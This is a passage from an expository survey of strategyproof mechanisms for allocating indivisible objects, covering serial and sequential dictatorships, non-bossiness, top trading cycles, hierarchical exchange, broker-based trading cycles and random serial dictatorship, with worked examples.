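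The order can depend on how agent 1's ranking compares with another agent's choice. Suppose agents 1 and 2 choose first and second among four agents. If agent 2 takes the object that agent 1 ranked second, agent 3 chooses next. Otherwise agent 4 does. This mechanism is neutral, and it is strategyproof because no agent's report affects her own turn. But it is bossy. Suppose agent 1 ranks a, b, c, d, agent 2 ranks b first, and agents 3 and 4 both prefer c to d. Agent 3 then gets c. If agent 1 moves c above b, agent 4 gets c instead, and agent 1 still gets a. Svensson's article also contains a bossy mechanism that is strategyproof, neutral and Pareto efficient.

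### Neutrality only when all rankings agree

The proof uses neutrality only at profiles where all agents submit the same ranking. Arunava Sen and Ankit Singh call this weaker condition unanimous profile neutrality. In *Priority Domains* (2026), they ask for which sets of permitted rankings the serial dictatorships are still the only possible mechanisms when this condition replaces neutrality. Feng and Coreno report that the set of all rankings is one such set.

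Singh's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the theory of allocation and voting* (2024), finds that any such set must contain all rankings if it satisfies a mild richness condition. But full neutrality is enough on a smaller set that Singh identifies, whose size relative to the set of all rankings is of order 1/n. The choice between the two versions of neutrality therefore matters mainly to an organiser who restricts the rankings that agents may submit.

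When there are more objects than agents, Sen and Singh also assume non-wastefulness, which means that no agent prefers an unused object to her own. The swap argument in step 2 makes this assumption unnecessary if all rankings are allowed. If only some rankings are allowed, the argument may not apply, because the swapped ranking may not be among them.

### Favouring the same agent in every tie

If two agents submit the same ranking, a deterministic mechanism must still give one of them a better object than the other. Feng and Coreno replace both neutrality and non-bossiness with a condition they call fair treatment of equals, which requires that, for each pair of agents, the same one gets the better object whenever the two submit the same ranking. Equivalently, a single priority order settles every tie between agents with the same ranking.

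A mechanism is a serial dictatorship if and only if it is non-wasteful, strategyproof and respects a fixed priority order, meaning that when two agents submit the same ranking, the one with higher priority gets the better object. To see why these conditions imply serial dictatorship, let agent 1 have the highest priority, and let x be her favourite object. By non-wastefulness, someone receives x. Suppose it is another agent, j. If j submits agent 1's ranking instead, strategyproofness requires that j still receive x, because x is at the top of this ranking and j could get it with her old report. But then agents 1 and j submit the same ranking and j gets the better object, which contradicts agent 1's priority. So agent 1 always gets her favourite. The same argument applies to the agent with the next priority and the objects that agent 1 leaves, since a change in j's report does not affect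 what agent 1 takes. Repeating it down the priority order shows that each agent gets her favourite among the objects left by those before her.

The condition applies only when two agents submit identical rankings, which seldom happens with many objects. With ten agents and ten objects, at least two agents submit the same ranking in only about one profile in 80,000. But strategyproofness extends the condition's effect to all the other profiles.

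Fair treatment of equals is much weaker on its own. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, agent 3 ranks b, a, c, and agent 1 has priority over agent 2, who has priority over agent 3. The serial dictatorship gives them a, b and c respectively, so one agent gets a first choice, one a second and one a third. Giving them a, c and b instead yields two first choices and one third choice. This also satisfies fair treatment of equals, because agent 1 still does better than agent 2, and agents 2 and 3 have different rankings. Svensson proposed a stricter condition in 1994, which requires that no agent envies anyone with a lower priority. The serial dictatorship is the only mechanism that satisfies both this condition and non-wastefulness, even without requiring strategyproofness.

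The theorem implies that any strategyproof and non-wasteful alternative to serial dictatorship must sometimes reverse a tie, meaning that two agents submit identical rankings at two profiles, and one does better at the first while the other does better at the second. In the four-agent example, agents 3 and 4 are such a pair. Whether a reversal is objectionable depends on its reason. If agent 3 wins some ties because she already lives in the apartment that both want, a housing association may consider this fair.

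### Sequential dictatorships

In a sequential dictatorship, agents also choose one at a time from the remaining objects, but who goes next can depend on who has taken what so far, and on nothing else in the reports. With three or more agents, this class is larger than the class of serial dictatorships. For example, agent 1 might go first, followed by agent 2 if agent 1 takes object a and by agent 3 otherwise.

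Feng and Coreno characterize this class with a weaker condition on ties, pairwise tie-breaking. When two agents report the same ranking, which of them gets the better object may depend on the other agents' reports but not on the ranking they share. A mechanism is non-wasteful, strategyproof and non-bossy and satisfies pairwise tie-breaking if and only if it is a sequential dictatorship.

Part of the proof shows that two agents never want to trade the objects they receive. Suppose agent i has x, agent j has y, and each prefers the other's object. By monotonicity, the assignment stays the same if both submit a ranking that starts with x, y, and also if both submit one that starts with y, x. Agent i therefore gets the object both rank first in the first case, and j gets it in the second. Only the pair's shared ranking has changed, so this violates pairwise tie-breaking.

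Two other results lead to the same class or nearly the same one. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang, 2023) summarizes a theorem by Marek Pycia and Utku Ünver about strategyproof mechanisms that always select the best assignment according to a social ranking of all assignments. This ranking must depend on the agents' reports in a way that meets conditions from Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting. Such mechanisms are almost sequential dictatorships. The exception is that when the last two agents both want the same one of the last two objects, who gets it may depend on which object it is, which violates pairwise tie-breaking. When agents can receive several objects and value them in combination, Papai (1996) showed that sequential dictatorships are the only strategyproof, non-bossy and Pareto efficient rules. Under a slightly stricter version of non-bossiness, only serial dictatorships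 remain.

Feng and Coreno also narrow sequential dictatorships to serial ones without assuming non-bossiness. The serial dictatorships are exactly the mechanisms that are non-wasteful and strategyproof and also meet two further conditions, pairwise tie-breaking and what Feng and Coreno call the identical-preference lower bound. The lower bound requires that each agent's object be at least as good as the one she would get if everyone else shared her ranking. A serial dictatorship satisfies it because at most k − 1 objects are gone when the kth agent chooses, so she gets one of her top k. Other sequential dictatorships violate it. For example, suppose agent 2 chooses second if agent 1 takes a, and agent 3 chooses second otherwise. If all three agents rank a, b, c, agent 2 gets b. If only agent 1's ranking changes, so that she prefers b to a, she takes b, agent 3 takes a, and agent 2 gets c,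 which she likes less than b.

For each condition in these three theorems, Feng and Coreno give a mechanism that violates it but satisfies the others in the same theorem.

| Condition | Mechanism that violates it | Example of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-wastefulness | A serial dictatorship that uses only n of the objects | An agent prefers an object that the mechanism never assigns |
| Strategyproofness | As many first choices as possible, then second choices, and so on, but agent k always gets one of her top k | Agents 1 and 3 rank a, b, c and agent 2 ranks b, c, a. Agent 3 gets c, but by reporting b, a, c she gets b |
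| Pairwise tie-breaking and fair treatment of equals | Top trading cycles in which agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c | If all rank a, b, c, agent 1 does better than agent 2. If agents 1 and 2 both move b to the top, agent 2 does better |
| Non-bossiness | Agent 2 goes before agent 3 only if agent 1 ranks x second | Agent 1 moves x down her list, keeps her own object and reverses the order |
| Identical-preference lower bound | The others choose in the order 2, …, n if agent 1 takes a, and in the reverse order otherwise | Agent 2 falls from second to last when agent 1 takes another object |

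The non-wastefulness example needs more objects than agents, because otherwise the condition always holds. The last two examples need at least three agents. With only two, every sequential dictatorship is a serial dictatorship, and non-bossiness and the lower bound are each redundant in the theorem that uses them.

### When agents may take nothing

Suppose agents may also choose the dummy object and rank it anywhere. The theorem based on fair treatment of equals still holds if the mechanism must also be individually rational, meaning that nobody receives an object she ranks below the dummy. Without this requirement, a serial dictatorship in which the last agent has to take a real object if one is left would also qualify. The theorem on sequential dictatorships extends in the same way.

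Neutrality among the real objects no longer fixes the order in which agents choose. As Feng and Coreno report, Pycia and Ünver showed in 2022 that the individually rational, non-wasteful, group strategyproof and neutral mechanisms are the binary serial dictatorships, in which the next agent may depend on which earlier agents took the dummy. For example, agent 2 may choose before agent 3 if agent 1 takes a real object, and after agent 3 if agent 1 takes the dummy. This rule is neutral because renaming the real objects does not affect it. But if agents 2 and 3 submit the same ranking, agent 1's choice determines which of them does better, so the rule violates fair treatment of equals.

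The rule satisfies the identical-preference lower bound. Agent 2 goes third only if agent 1 has taken the dummy, so at most one real object has been taken when she chooses. Feng and Coreno show that a sequential dictatorship satisfies the bound exactly when there is a priority order in which the kth agent always chooses after at most k − 1 real objects have been taken. With an outside option, rules other than serial dictatorships can therefore satisfy the bound.

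### The case for and against non-bossiness

Svensson's theorem assumes non-bossiness, and it is disputed whether bossiness is a good reason to exclude a mechanism. One argument for requiring non-bossiness is that, together with strategyproofness, it rules out every manipulation by a group. In the four-agent example, agent 4 could ask agent 1 to move c above b. Thomson notes that such a deal is particularly safe when the mechanism is strategyproof. Agent 1 gets the same object either way, and agent 4 can do no better than report truthfully.

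Non-bossiness adds protection only against misreports by groups in which some member gains nothing and needs another reason to take part. In the bossy four-agent mechanism, for example, no group can misreport so that all its members gain, because agent 1 already gets her favourite, agent 2 gets the best of the rest, and agents 3 and 4 cannot change their order on their own.

If that reason is a payment, non-bossiness is too weak. Suppose the agents in the running profile choose in the order 1, 3, 2. Agent 1 gets a, agent 3 gets b and agent 2 gets c. If agent 1 reports b as her favourite, she gets b, agent 3 gets c and agent 2 gets a. If agent 2 gains more from this than agent 1 loses, the two can agree on a price. Serial dictatorship is non-bossy but does not prevent such deals. Thomson therefore argues that anyone worried about collusion should require protection at least against misreports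 by pairs and, if payments are possible, against bribes. Where strategyproofness and non-bossiness together are equivalent to group strategyproofness, as they are here, he would rather assume group strategyproofness directly. He also doubts that large groups can coordinate well enough to justify that assumption.

Another possible reason is that agent 1 cares a little about what others receive. The standard model excludes such concerns, but Paes Leme and colleagues give each agent a hidden secondary goal, which matters only when her own outcome is the same either way. Their example is a broker who represents two buyers in an auction and, among bids that are equally good for one client, chooses the one that helps the other. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if there are only two bidders, the loser can make the item free for the winner by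 bidding zero. Paes Leme and colleagues show that a mechanism is immune to manipulation by agents with such goals exactly when it is strategyproof and non-bossy. Secondary goals are a better reason than bribery to require non-bossiness in an assignment problem, for instance when one adviser fills in the rankings of several families. They are a weak reason when agents do not know one another or cannot predict the other reports.

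Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness and defended it on grounds of simplicity. Thomson replies that some bossy rules are simple in their sense and some non-bossy rules are not.

Others connect non-bossiness to fairness through two stronger properties. A mechanism is consistent if, after some agents leave with their objects, running it again for the rest gives each of them the same object as before. Consistency implies non-bossiness. If an agent gets the same object under two reports, removing her and that object leaves the same smaller problem in both cases, so the others must get the same objects too. Solidarity requires that when one agent's preferences change, either none of the others is worse off or none is better off. If she keeps her object, the others have the same objects to divide, and under a Pareto efficient mechanism any change in who gets them would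 help some and hurt others. Solidarity rules this out, so their assignments must stay the same. Thomson accepts both implications but notes that non-bossiness covers only the case where a single agent changes her report and keeps her object. Anyone who values solidarity has reason to require it in general. Non-bossiness also allows lopsided outcomes, since a serial dictatorship is non-bossy but always gives the first agent her favourite object and the last agent whatever is left.

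Singh defends non-bossiness differently, arguing that requiring it may not reduce welfare. He considers three agents, three objects and a planner who maximizes expected total welfare when all preference profiles are equally likely. For every strategyproof, neutral and efficient mechanism, some strategyproof, neutral and non-bossy mechanism has the same expected welfare. By Svensson's theorem, the non-bossy mechanism is a serial dictatorship.

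For example, suppose agent 1 takes her favourite, agent 2 has first claim to agent 1's second choice, agent 3 has first claim to the remaining object, and agents 2 and 3 trade if both want to. At the running profile, agent 2 gets b, but if agent 1 swaps b and c in her ranking, agent 3 gets b, so the mechanism is bossy. As in the serial dictatorship with order 1, 2, 3, agents 2 and 3 both get their preferred remaining object if they prefer different ones, and exactly one of them does if they prefer the same one. Expected total welfare is therefore equal in the two mechanisms when the agents' utilities follow the same distribution. Singh conjectures that the result holds for any number of agents and has proved it for a special class of bossy mechanisms.

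## Deterministic mechanisms based on ownership and trade

Neutrality prevents a mechanism from giving anyone a special claim to a particular object, but many organisers want such claims. A tenant will not join a reassignment of apartments that could leave her worse off, and a college may let some students keep last year's room. Without neutrality, strategyproofness and non-bossiness no longer imply Pareto efficiency. For example, a mechanism that always gives a to agent 1, b to agent 2 and c to agent 3 satisfies both conditions, but it is inefficient when two agents prefer each other's objects. Efficiency therefore has to be required separately. This section still assumes that each object has only one copy.

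### When every agent owns an object

Suppose there are as many objects as agents and each agent owns one. Individual rationality now means that no agent gets an object she ranks below her own. Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is strategyproof, individually rational and Pareto efficient. Svensson's theorem on owned objects leads to the same mechanism. Ma's conditions do not include non-bossiness, but top trading cycles is non-bossy, so no bossy mechanism satisfies them.

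To see why, take any profile and any cycle from the first round of top trading cycles, where each agent's favourite object belongs to the next agent. Suppose every agent in the cycle submits a ranking that keeps her favourite first and puts her own object second. By individual rationality, each gets one of these two objects. If one agent keeps her own object, the agent before her cannot get it and must keep her own too, and so on around the cycle. So either all of them trade or none do, and efficiency requires that they all trade.

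Now let the agents in the cycle return to their true rankings in any order. Suppose some have returned, and that everyone in the cycle gets her favourite whenever fewer have. Each agent who has returned must still get her favourite, because otherwise she could gain by submitting the other ranking. The next agent in the cycle has then lost her own object, so she also gets her favourite if she has not returned. By induction, the whole cycle trades at the true profile. The same argument then applies to the remaining agents and objects.

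The proof requires only that agents may move their own object up to second place in their ranking. *TTC Domains* (2025) shows that a condition of this kind is enough for uniqueness when agents may submit only some rankings.

Ma also showed that each of the three conditions is needed. Serial dictatorship violates only individual rationality, and letting everyone keep her own object violates only efficiency. One mechanism that violates only strategyproofness selects, from the assignments that give nobody an object worse than her own, the best one for agent 1, breaking ties in favour of agent 2 and then agent 3. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c. Agent 1 ranks b, a, c, agent 2 ranks c, a, b, and agent 3 ranks b, c, a. Agent 1 gets b, agent 2 gets a and agent 3 keeps c. If agent 2 instead reports c, b, a, she ranks a below her own object, so agent 1 can no longer get b. Agents 2 and 3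 then swap, which gives agent 2 her favourite object, c.

### Conditions on pairs of agents

Pareto efficiency rules out unused gains from trade in groups of any size. *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects* (Ekici 2024) requires only pair efficiency, meaning that no two agents prefer each other's assigned objects to their own. A swap between two agents is easier to find and carry out than a trade among many.

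Pair efficiency alone allows a lot of waste. Suppose the objects lie on a circle and each agent ranks them clockwise, starting from a different one. Giving everyone her favourite is then the only Pareto efficient assignment, but with n ≥ 7 agents, more than 2ⁿ assignments are pair efficient. For example, if three agents rank the objects a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, all three can get their second choices without any two of them wanting to swap.

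Ekici nevertheless proved that top trading cycles is the only mechanism that is strategyproof, individually rational and pair efficient. The proof of Ma's theorem above uses efficiency only to rule out the case in which everyone in a cycle ranks her own object second and keeps it. Pair efficiency rules out that case directly when the cycle has two agents.

In a cycle of three, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c, respectively. From best to worst, agent 1 reports b, a, c, agent 2 reports c, b, a, and agent 3 reports a, c, b. Suppose they all keep their own objects.

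1. Agent 1 changes her report to b, c, a. She cannot get b, because she would then have gained by misreporting at the original profile. If she got c, agent 2 would have to keep b, and agents 1 and 2 would want to swap. So she still has a.
2. Agent 1 changes her report again, to c, a, b. She cannot get c, because she would then have gained from this report in step 1. She therefore keeps a, agent 3 has to keep c, and the two want to swap, which contradicts pair efficiency.

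Ekici uses the same device to shorten longer cycles by one agent at a time.

Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, consider swaps of the objects that agents own at the outset instead of the objects they receive. Pair rationality requires that no two agents can swap their own objects so that one does better than in the chosen assignment and the other does no worse. Top trading cycles is also the only mechanism that is strategyproof, individually rational and pair rational. In fact, three weaker requirements are enough alongside strategyproofness:

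- An agent whose favourite is her own object keeps it.
- Two agents whose favourites are each other's objects swap.
- If one agent's favourite belongs to a second agent, who ranks the first agent's object second, then the second agent gets her favourite or the two swap.

These results cause difficulties for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. Large exchanges are hard to organise, so programmes limit their size. Top trading cycles can require a cycle that includes every agent, so under any smaller cap no strategyproof mechanism can satisfy the three requirements. If only two agents at a time may swap, even the third requirement alone cannot be met at some profiles. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c and rank b, c, a; c, a, b; and a, b, c. If agents 1 and 2 swap, agent 3 keeps c, and agents 2 and 3 would both prefer to swap with each other.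 The other two swaps fail in the same way, and so does leaving everything in place.

### Hierarchical exchange

If nobody owns the objects at first, the designer can assign ownership and let the agents trade. *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (Pápai 2000) describes all the mechanisms of this kind. Each object has an inheritance tree with its initial owner at the root. For each other object she might leave with, a branch leads to the agent who would then inherit the tree's object. Each heir has branches of her own, and so on. An agent can own several objects or none.

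In each round, the agents trade as in top trading cycles, and any unassigned objects that departing agents owned pass to their heirs. When each agent starts with one object, nothing is left to inherit and the rule is ordinary top trading cycles. In serial and sequential dictatorships, a single agent owns all the remaining objects in each round.

For example, suppose agent 1 starts with a and b, and agent 2 starts with c. If agent 1 leaves with a, agent 3 inherits b. If she leaves with b, agent 2 inherits a. She can get c only by trading with agent 2, and agent 3 then receives the last object. As in the running profile, agent 2 ranks the objects b, a, c and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. The assignment depends on agent 1's favourite as follows.

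| Agent 1's favourite | Round 1 | Afterwards | Objects of agents 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Agent 1 takes a | Agent 3 inherits b and keeps it; agent 2 keeps c | a, c, b |
| b | Agent 1 takes b | Agent 2 inherits a and keeps it; agent 3 gets c | b, a, c |
| c | Agents 1 and 2 trade b for c | Agent 3 gets a | c, b, a |

If agent 1 took a and agent 3 preferred c to b, agents 2 and 3 would trade in the second round. The mechanism is not a sequential dictatorship, because no agent has first choice among all the objects. If agents 1 and 2 both rank c first, agent 2 keeps it, and if they both rank a first, agent 1 keeps it.

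An owner must keep her objects until she leaves. Suppose instead that agent 1 owns a, agent 2 owns b and c, and both b and c pass to agent 3 as soon as agent 1 leaves with a. If everyone prefers a to b and b to c, agent 1 takes a, agent 3 takes b and agent 2 gets c. Agent 2 could have taken b in the first round by ranking it first. When ownership lasts, the set of objects an agent could obtain never shrinks before she leaves, so she loses nothing by waiting for her favourite.

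Pápai proved that a mechanism is a hierarchical exchange if and only if it is group strategyproof, Pareto efficient and reallocation-proof. Reallocation-proofness means that two agents can't submit false rankings and then swap the objects they receive so that one does better than under truthful reports and the other does no worse. It only rules out swaps where neither agent could have changed the assignment by submitting her false ranking alone.

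Pápai pointed out that without this last clause, reallocation-proofness would conflict with group strategyproofness and efficiency. In the last section's example of a deal under serial dictatorship, agent 1 takes b instead of a, which leaves a for agent 2. If the two then swap, agent 1 still ends up with a, and agent 2 gets b, her favourite. This does not violate reallocation-proofness, because agent 1's false report changes the assignment by itself.

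### Brokers

Reallocation-proofness is harder to defend than the other two conditions because it excludes some deals between pairs of agents but not others that are just as profitable. *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources* (Pycia and Ünver, 2017) drops this condition and arrives at a class of mechanisms called trading cycles, in which an agent can control an object without fully owning it. An owner may keep her object or trade it, while a broker may trade hers but can keep it only if no one else wants it.

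Suppose agent 1 brokers a, agent 2 owns b and agent 3 owns c. The agents trade in cycles as before, except that agent 1 must point to her favourite object other than a as long as someone else remains. If all three rank the objects a, b, c, agent 1 points to b and agents 2 and 3 point to a. Agent 1 then trades a for b with agent 2, and agent 3 keeps c. If agent 1 reports a, c, b instead, she trades a for c with agent 3, and agent 2 keeps b.

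No hierarchical exchange gives both of these outcomes, because all agents rank a first in both cases and the initial owner of a would keep it each time. Here, agent 1's second choice determines who gets a.

The mechanism is Pareto efficient because agent 1 fails to get her favourite only if someone else ranks it first among the remaining objects. It is also strategyproof, since agent 1 cannot obtain a by waiting. An owner who wants a stays until a has been assigned. At the running profile, agent 2 keeps b, agent 3 keeps c, and agent 1 receives a because nobody else has asked for it.

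But the mechanism is not reallocation-proof. Suppose agent 1 ranks a, c, b, agent 2 ranks b first and agent 3 ranks a first. Agents 1 and 3 trade, so agent 1 gets c, agent 2 keeps b and agent 3 gets a. If agents 1 and 2 both report a, b, c, they trade with each other, so agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a. They can then swap, so agent 1 gets her favourite, a, and agent 2 gets b back. Neither could have changed the assignment alone. If only agent 1 misreports, agent 2 keeps b and agents 1 and 3 trade as before. If only agent 2 misreports, agents 1 and 3 trade immediately and agent 2 is left with b.

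A broker is useful when an organiser wants to keep a particular agent away from a particular object. In an example from Pycia and Ünver, a manager wants to avoid giving a certain task to a certain employee unless efficiency requires it. Under hierarchical exchange, the employee cannot own anything until that task has been assigned or everyone else has left. If the manager makes him the broker of the task instead, the employee is never worse off and sometimes better off. In the mechanism above, let agent 1 be the employee and a the task. If all agents rank a, b, c, agent 1 gets b. He would get c under a hierarchical exchange in which agent 2 initially owns a and b, and agent 3 initially owns c and inherits b. According to the draft Pycia and Ünver (2011), if the manager wants to keep two tasks from the employee, he cannot control anything until someone else has taken one of them.

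### The rules for owners and brokers

A trading cycles mechanism has to specify who controls each remaining object, and in which role, for every possible set of earlier departures. Pycia and Ünver show that these control rights must satisfy six requirements. Three apply at each stage:

- There is at most one broker.
- A broker controls no other object.
- The last remaining agent owns everything that is left.

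The other three link each stage to later ones:

- An owner keeps her objects until she leaves.
- A broker keeps her role as long as at least two of the current owners remain. If only one of them remains, that owner may take over the brokered object.
- If an owner leaves with an object that another agent controls, that agent inherits everything else the owner had.

The condition on how long a broker keeps her role ensures that she does not lose by waiting to trade. Suppose agents 1, 3 and 4 own a, c and d, agent 2 brokers b, and b passes to agent 4 as soon as agent 1 leaves with a, even though agents 3 and 4 remain. Agents 1 and 2 rank a first, agents 3 and 4 rank b first, and agents 2 and 3 rank c second. If everyone is truthful, agent 1 takes a, agent 4 takes b, agent 3 keeps c, and agent 2 gets d. But if agent 2 falsely ranks c first, she can get it by trading b to agent 3 in the first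 round.

There can be only one broker, except that when exactly three agents and three objects remain, each agent may broker one of the objects. The agents start by pointing to their favourites, and an agent in a cycle has to move on to her next choice whenever someone outside the cycle points to the same object. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 broker a, b and c, agent 1 ranks a, b, c, agent 2 ranks b, a, c and agent 3 ranks a first. Agent 1 gives up a because agent 3 points to it, and points to b. Agent 2 then gives up b because agent 1 points to it, and gives up a because agent 3 points to it. Agent 1 gets b, agent 2 gets c and agent 3 gets a. Early drafts of the theorem ruled out this case by mistake, and Sophie Bade found the error. The corrected algorithm appears in the supplement to the 2017 article.

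Top trading cycles can also be run using forced concessions of this kind instead of ownership. It is one of the mechanisms in *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023), in which everyone starts with her favourite object and, whenever the resulting assignment is impossible, a fixed rule determines who must move on to her next choice.

### Why there are no others

A deterministic mechanism is group strategyproof and Pareto efficient if and only if it is a trading cycles mechanism. The main step in the proof is to show that any such mechanism implicitly gives every object either an owner or a broker. Pycia and Ünver identify the owner or broker of an object a by examining profiles at which all agents rank a first.

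1. If the agents also agree on their second choice, who gets a does not depend on the rest of their rankings.
2. If the same agent gets a whatever the common second choice is, she owns a. She then gets it whenever she ranks it first, even if others do not. Moving a down in the other rankings only lowers an object that those agents did not receive, so by monotonicity the assignment stays the same.
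3. If who gets a depends on the common second choice, one agent always gets that second choice, and she is the broker. In the three-agent example, agent 2 gets a if everyone ranks b second and agent 3 gets it if everyone ranks c second. Agent 1 gets the second choice in both cases.
4. To find the control rights after some agents have left, let those agents rank the objects they took first. Let the others rank these objects last and agree on a favourite among the rest, and repeat the steps above.

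One then checks that the control rights found in this way satisfy the requirements and shows, round by round, that trading with them produces the original mechanism's assignment. The proof of the converse, that every trading cycles mechanism is group strategyproof, uses the fact that an agent's report cannot affect anyone's control rights before she leaves.

Svensson's characterization of serial dictatorship follows from this theorem. A neutral and group strategyproof mechanism is Pareto efficient, so it must be a trading cycles mechanism. While at least two agents remain, someone owns an object, except in the case with three brokers, which is not neutral. By neutrality, that owner must own all the remaining objects.

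The theorem also covers problems in which only some agents own objects, such as dormitories where returning students may keep their rooms. An efficient, group strategyproof mechanism is individually rational exactly when it can be run as trading cycles in which these agents own their objects from the start. If every agent owns an object, the mechanism must be a hierarchical exchange, because a broker controls only one object and does not own it. Kidney exchange with additional donors who are not tied to any patient fits this case, because every patient brings her own donor.

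Demeulemeester and Klaus show in *Pairwise efficiency and monotonicity imply Pareto efficiency in (probabilistic) object allocation* that a monotonic mechanism is Pareto efficient if it is non-wasteful and no two agents want to swap objects. Group strategyproofness is equivalent to monotonicity here, so efficiency in the theorem can again be weakened, to non-wastefulness and the absence of such swaps.

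The class is large, so an organiser needs other criteria to choose from it. One is balancedness, which requires that, for every k, all agents get their kth choice at the same number of preference profiles. *Balanced House Allocation* (2021) shows that the balanced mechanisms in the class are essentially those in which each agent starts with one object and trades, plus the mechanisms with three brokers when there are exactly three agents. Balancedness matters only if the agents' roles are fixed, because all the mechanisms in the class give the same probabilities over allocations when the organiser assigns the roles at random.

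### Choosing the best assignment by a social ranking

The same mechanisms also solve a welfare problem. Suppose a planner uses the agents' reports to rank whole assignments, subject to conditions from Arrow's theory of voting. If one assignment is better than another for some agents and worse for none, she must rank it higher. Her comparison of two assignments may depend only on how the agents compare those two. If she has to rank every pair of assignments, strategyproofness leaves little more than sequential dictatorships, as in the theorem reported in the last section. But she may also be allowed to leave some pairs unranked, as long as one assignment is always best. *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in the Allocation of Discrete Resources*, by Pycia and Ünver, shows that the strategyproof mechanisms that always select the best assignment are then exactly those that are group strategyproof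 and Pareto efficient.

This result does not assume non-bossiness, because Arrow's conditions imply it. Suppose agent 1 could move b from agent 2 to agent 3 by changing her report, without changing her own object. She is indifferent between the two assignments, and the other reports are the same, so nobody's comparison of the two assignments has changed. The planner therefore cannot prefer one assignment before the change and the other after it.

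Pycia and Ünver also interpret Arrow's condition on comparisons as a requirement that outsiders can audit the mechanism. A later version, *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, shows that every auditable mechanism is non-bossy, and that every mechanism that is both non-bossy and strategyproof is auditable. An organiser who wants auditability therefore has a reason to require non-bossiness even if collusion is not a concern. *Ordinal Simplicity in Discrete Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Ünver, 2025) shows that every group strategyproof mechanism uses only rankings, so an organiser who requires group strategyproofness gains nothing by asking agents how strongly they prefer one object to another.

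### Bossy mechanisms

The theorem on trading cycles does not cover bossy mechanisms that are strategyproof and efficient. Suppose agent 1 always gets her favourite of three objects, and her full ranking determines how agents 2 and 3 share the other two. There are four strategyproof and efficient ways for two agents to share two objects, since the designer chooses, for each object, who gets it when both want it. Agent 1 can submit six rankings, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 mechanisms of this kind. If the mechanism must be non-bossy, the sharing can depend only on agent 1's favourite, which leaves 4³ = 64.

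This way of counting mechanisms works only because agent 1 always chooses first. No comparable description is available for the whole class, so someone who proposes a bossy mechanism has to verify directly that it is strategyproof, for instance with the swap test.

Some additional conditions rule out bossy mechanisms without explicitly requiring nonbossiness. One is consistency, the condition from the last section on running the mechanism again after some agents have left. Velez (2014) showed that, with at least four objects, a mechanism is fully efficient, group strategyproof and reallocation-proof if it is strategyproof, efficient when only two agents take part, and consistent when run again for two agents. Only certain hierarchical exchanges therefore meet these requirements.

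### Ties and outside options

The theorem assumes that agents rank the objects strictly. Pycia and Ünver cite a 2002 result by Lars Ehlers that no mechanism is both group strategyproof and Pareto efficient if agents may be indifferent between any objects.

The theorem also assumes that there are enough objects for everyone and that agents cannot choose to take nothing. If agents may take nothing but must rank this last, the theorem holds unchanged. If they may rank the outside option anywhere, every object still has an owner or a broker, but the procedure needs an adjustment for brokers. A broker whose favourite is the object she brokers and whose second choice is to take nothing must wait until an owner ranks that object first among the remaining objects before she may leave with nothing. If she left at once, the object might go unassigned although she wanted it.

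## Whether efficiency, equal treatment and strategyproofness leave only random serial dictatorship

Since no deterministic mechanism satisfies equal treatment of equals, an organiser who requires it has to use a lottery. She could take one of the deterministic mechanisms from the last two sections and draw the agents' roles at random. According to Basteck, Sophie Bade proved in 2020 that this produces random serial dictatorship if the deterministic mechanism is strategyproof, non-bossy and Pareto efficient.

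Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that, for three agents and three objects, RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies ex-post efficiency, equal treatment of equals and strategyproofness (hereafter "the three axioms"). For more than twenty years nobody knew whether this holds for larger problems. RSD is the only such mechanism for up to three agents and for four agents with four objects, but not for any other size. In what follows, each object has one copy, and two mechanisms count as the same if they give the same probabilities at every profile.

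### Random mechanisms that no lottery over deterministic ones produces

Pycia and Ünver showed in 2015 that some strategyproof random mechanisms are not lotteries over strategyproof deterministic ones, so one cannot always study random mechanisms through their deterministic parts. A counterexample needs only three objects and one agent whose report matters. Suppose a mechanism gives agent 1 her first and second choices with probability 1/2 each, and the other agents share what is left at random, whatever they report. Agent 1 is certain to get one of her top two objects, and no false ranking gives her more than an even chance of her favourite, so the mechanism is strategyproof.

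With the other reports fixed, a strategyproof deterministic mechanism always gives agent 1 the best object from some fixed set. If such a mechanism is part of the lottery, its set must contain at least two objects, because otherwise she would get her last choice under some rankings. She then gets her first choice under at least four of the six possible rankings. Averaged over the rankings, any lottery over such mechanisms therefore gives her her first choice with probability at least 2/3. The mechanism above gives it with probability 1/2, so it is not such a lottery.

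That mechanism is inefficient, but requiring efficiency does not rule out such cases in assignment. It does in voting, where Gibbard showed that every strategyproof and ex-post efficient rule is a lottery over dictatorships. Bade conjectured that something similar holds for assignment and would lead to a characterization of RSD. Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023), in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, refuted the conjecture for three or more agents and as many objects. For three agents, linear constraints describe the strategyproof and ex-post efficient mechanisms, so these mechanisms form a polyhedron. If all its corners were deterministic, every mechanism in it would be a lottery over them. By maximizing in random directions, Brandt and colleagues found corners that are not deterministic, including a mechanism whose probabilities are all 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To extend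 the result to more agents, they let the additional agents choose first in a fixed order.

### How swaps determine the probabilities for three agents

For small problems, one can instead work out the probabilities directly from the swap conditions. In the running profile, agent 1 ranks a, b, c; agent 2 ranks b, a, c; and agent 3 ranks b, c, a. Under any mechanism that satisfies the three axioms, agent 1 gets a or c and agent 3 gets b or c, because this holds in every efficient assignment.

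1. Let agent 3 swap c and a. By upper invariance, her chance of b does not change. Agents 2 and 3 now both report b, a, c, and agent 1 still cannot get b in an efficient assignment. By equal treatment, agents 2 and 3 each get b with probability 1/2. At the running profile, agent 3 therefore gets b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/2, and agent 2 gets b with probability 1/2.
2. Go back to the running profile and let agent 1 swap a and b. By lower invariance, her chance of c does not change. Agents 1 and 2 now both report b, a, c, and agent 3 cannot get a, so agents 1 and 2 each get a with probability 1/2.
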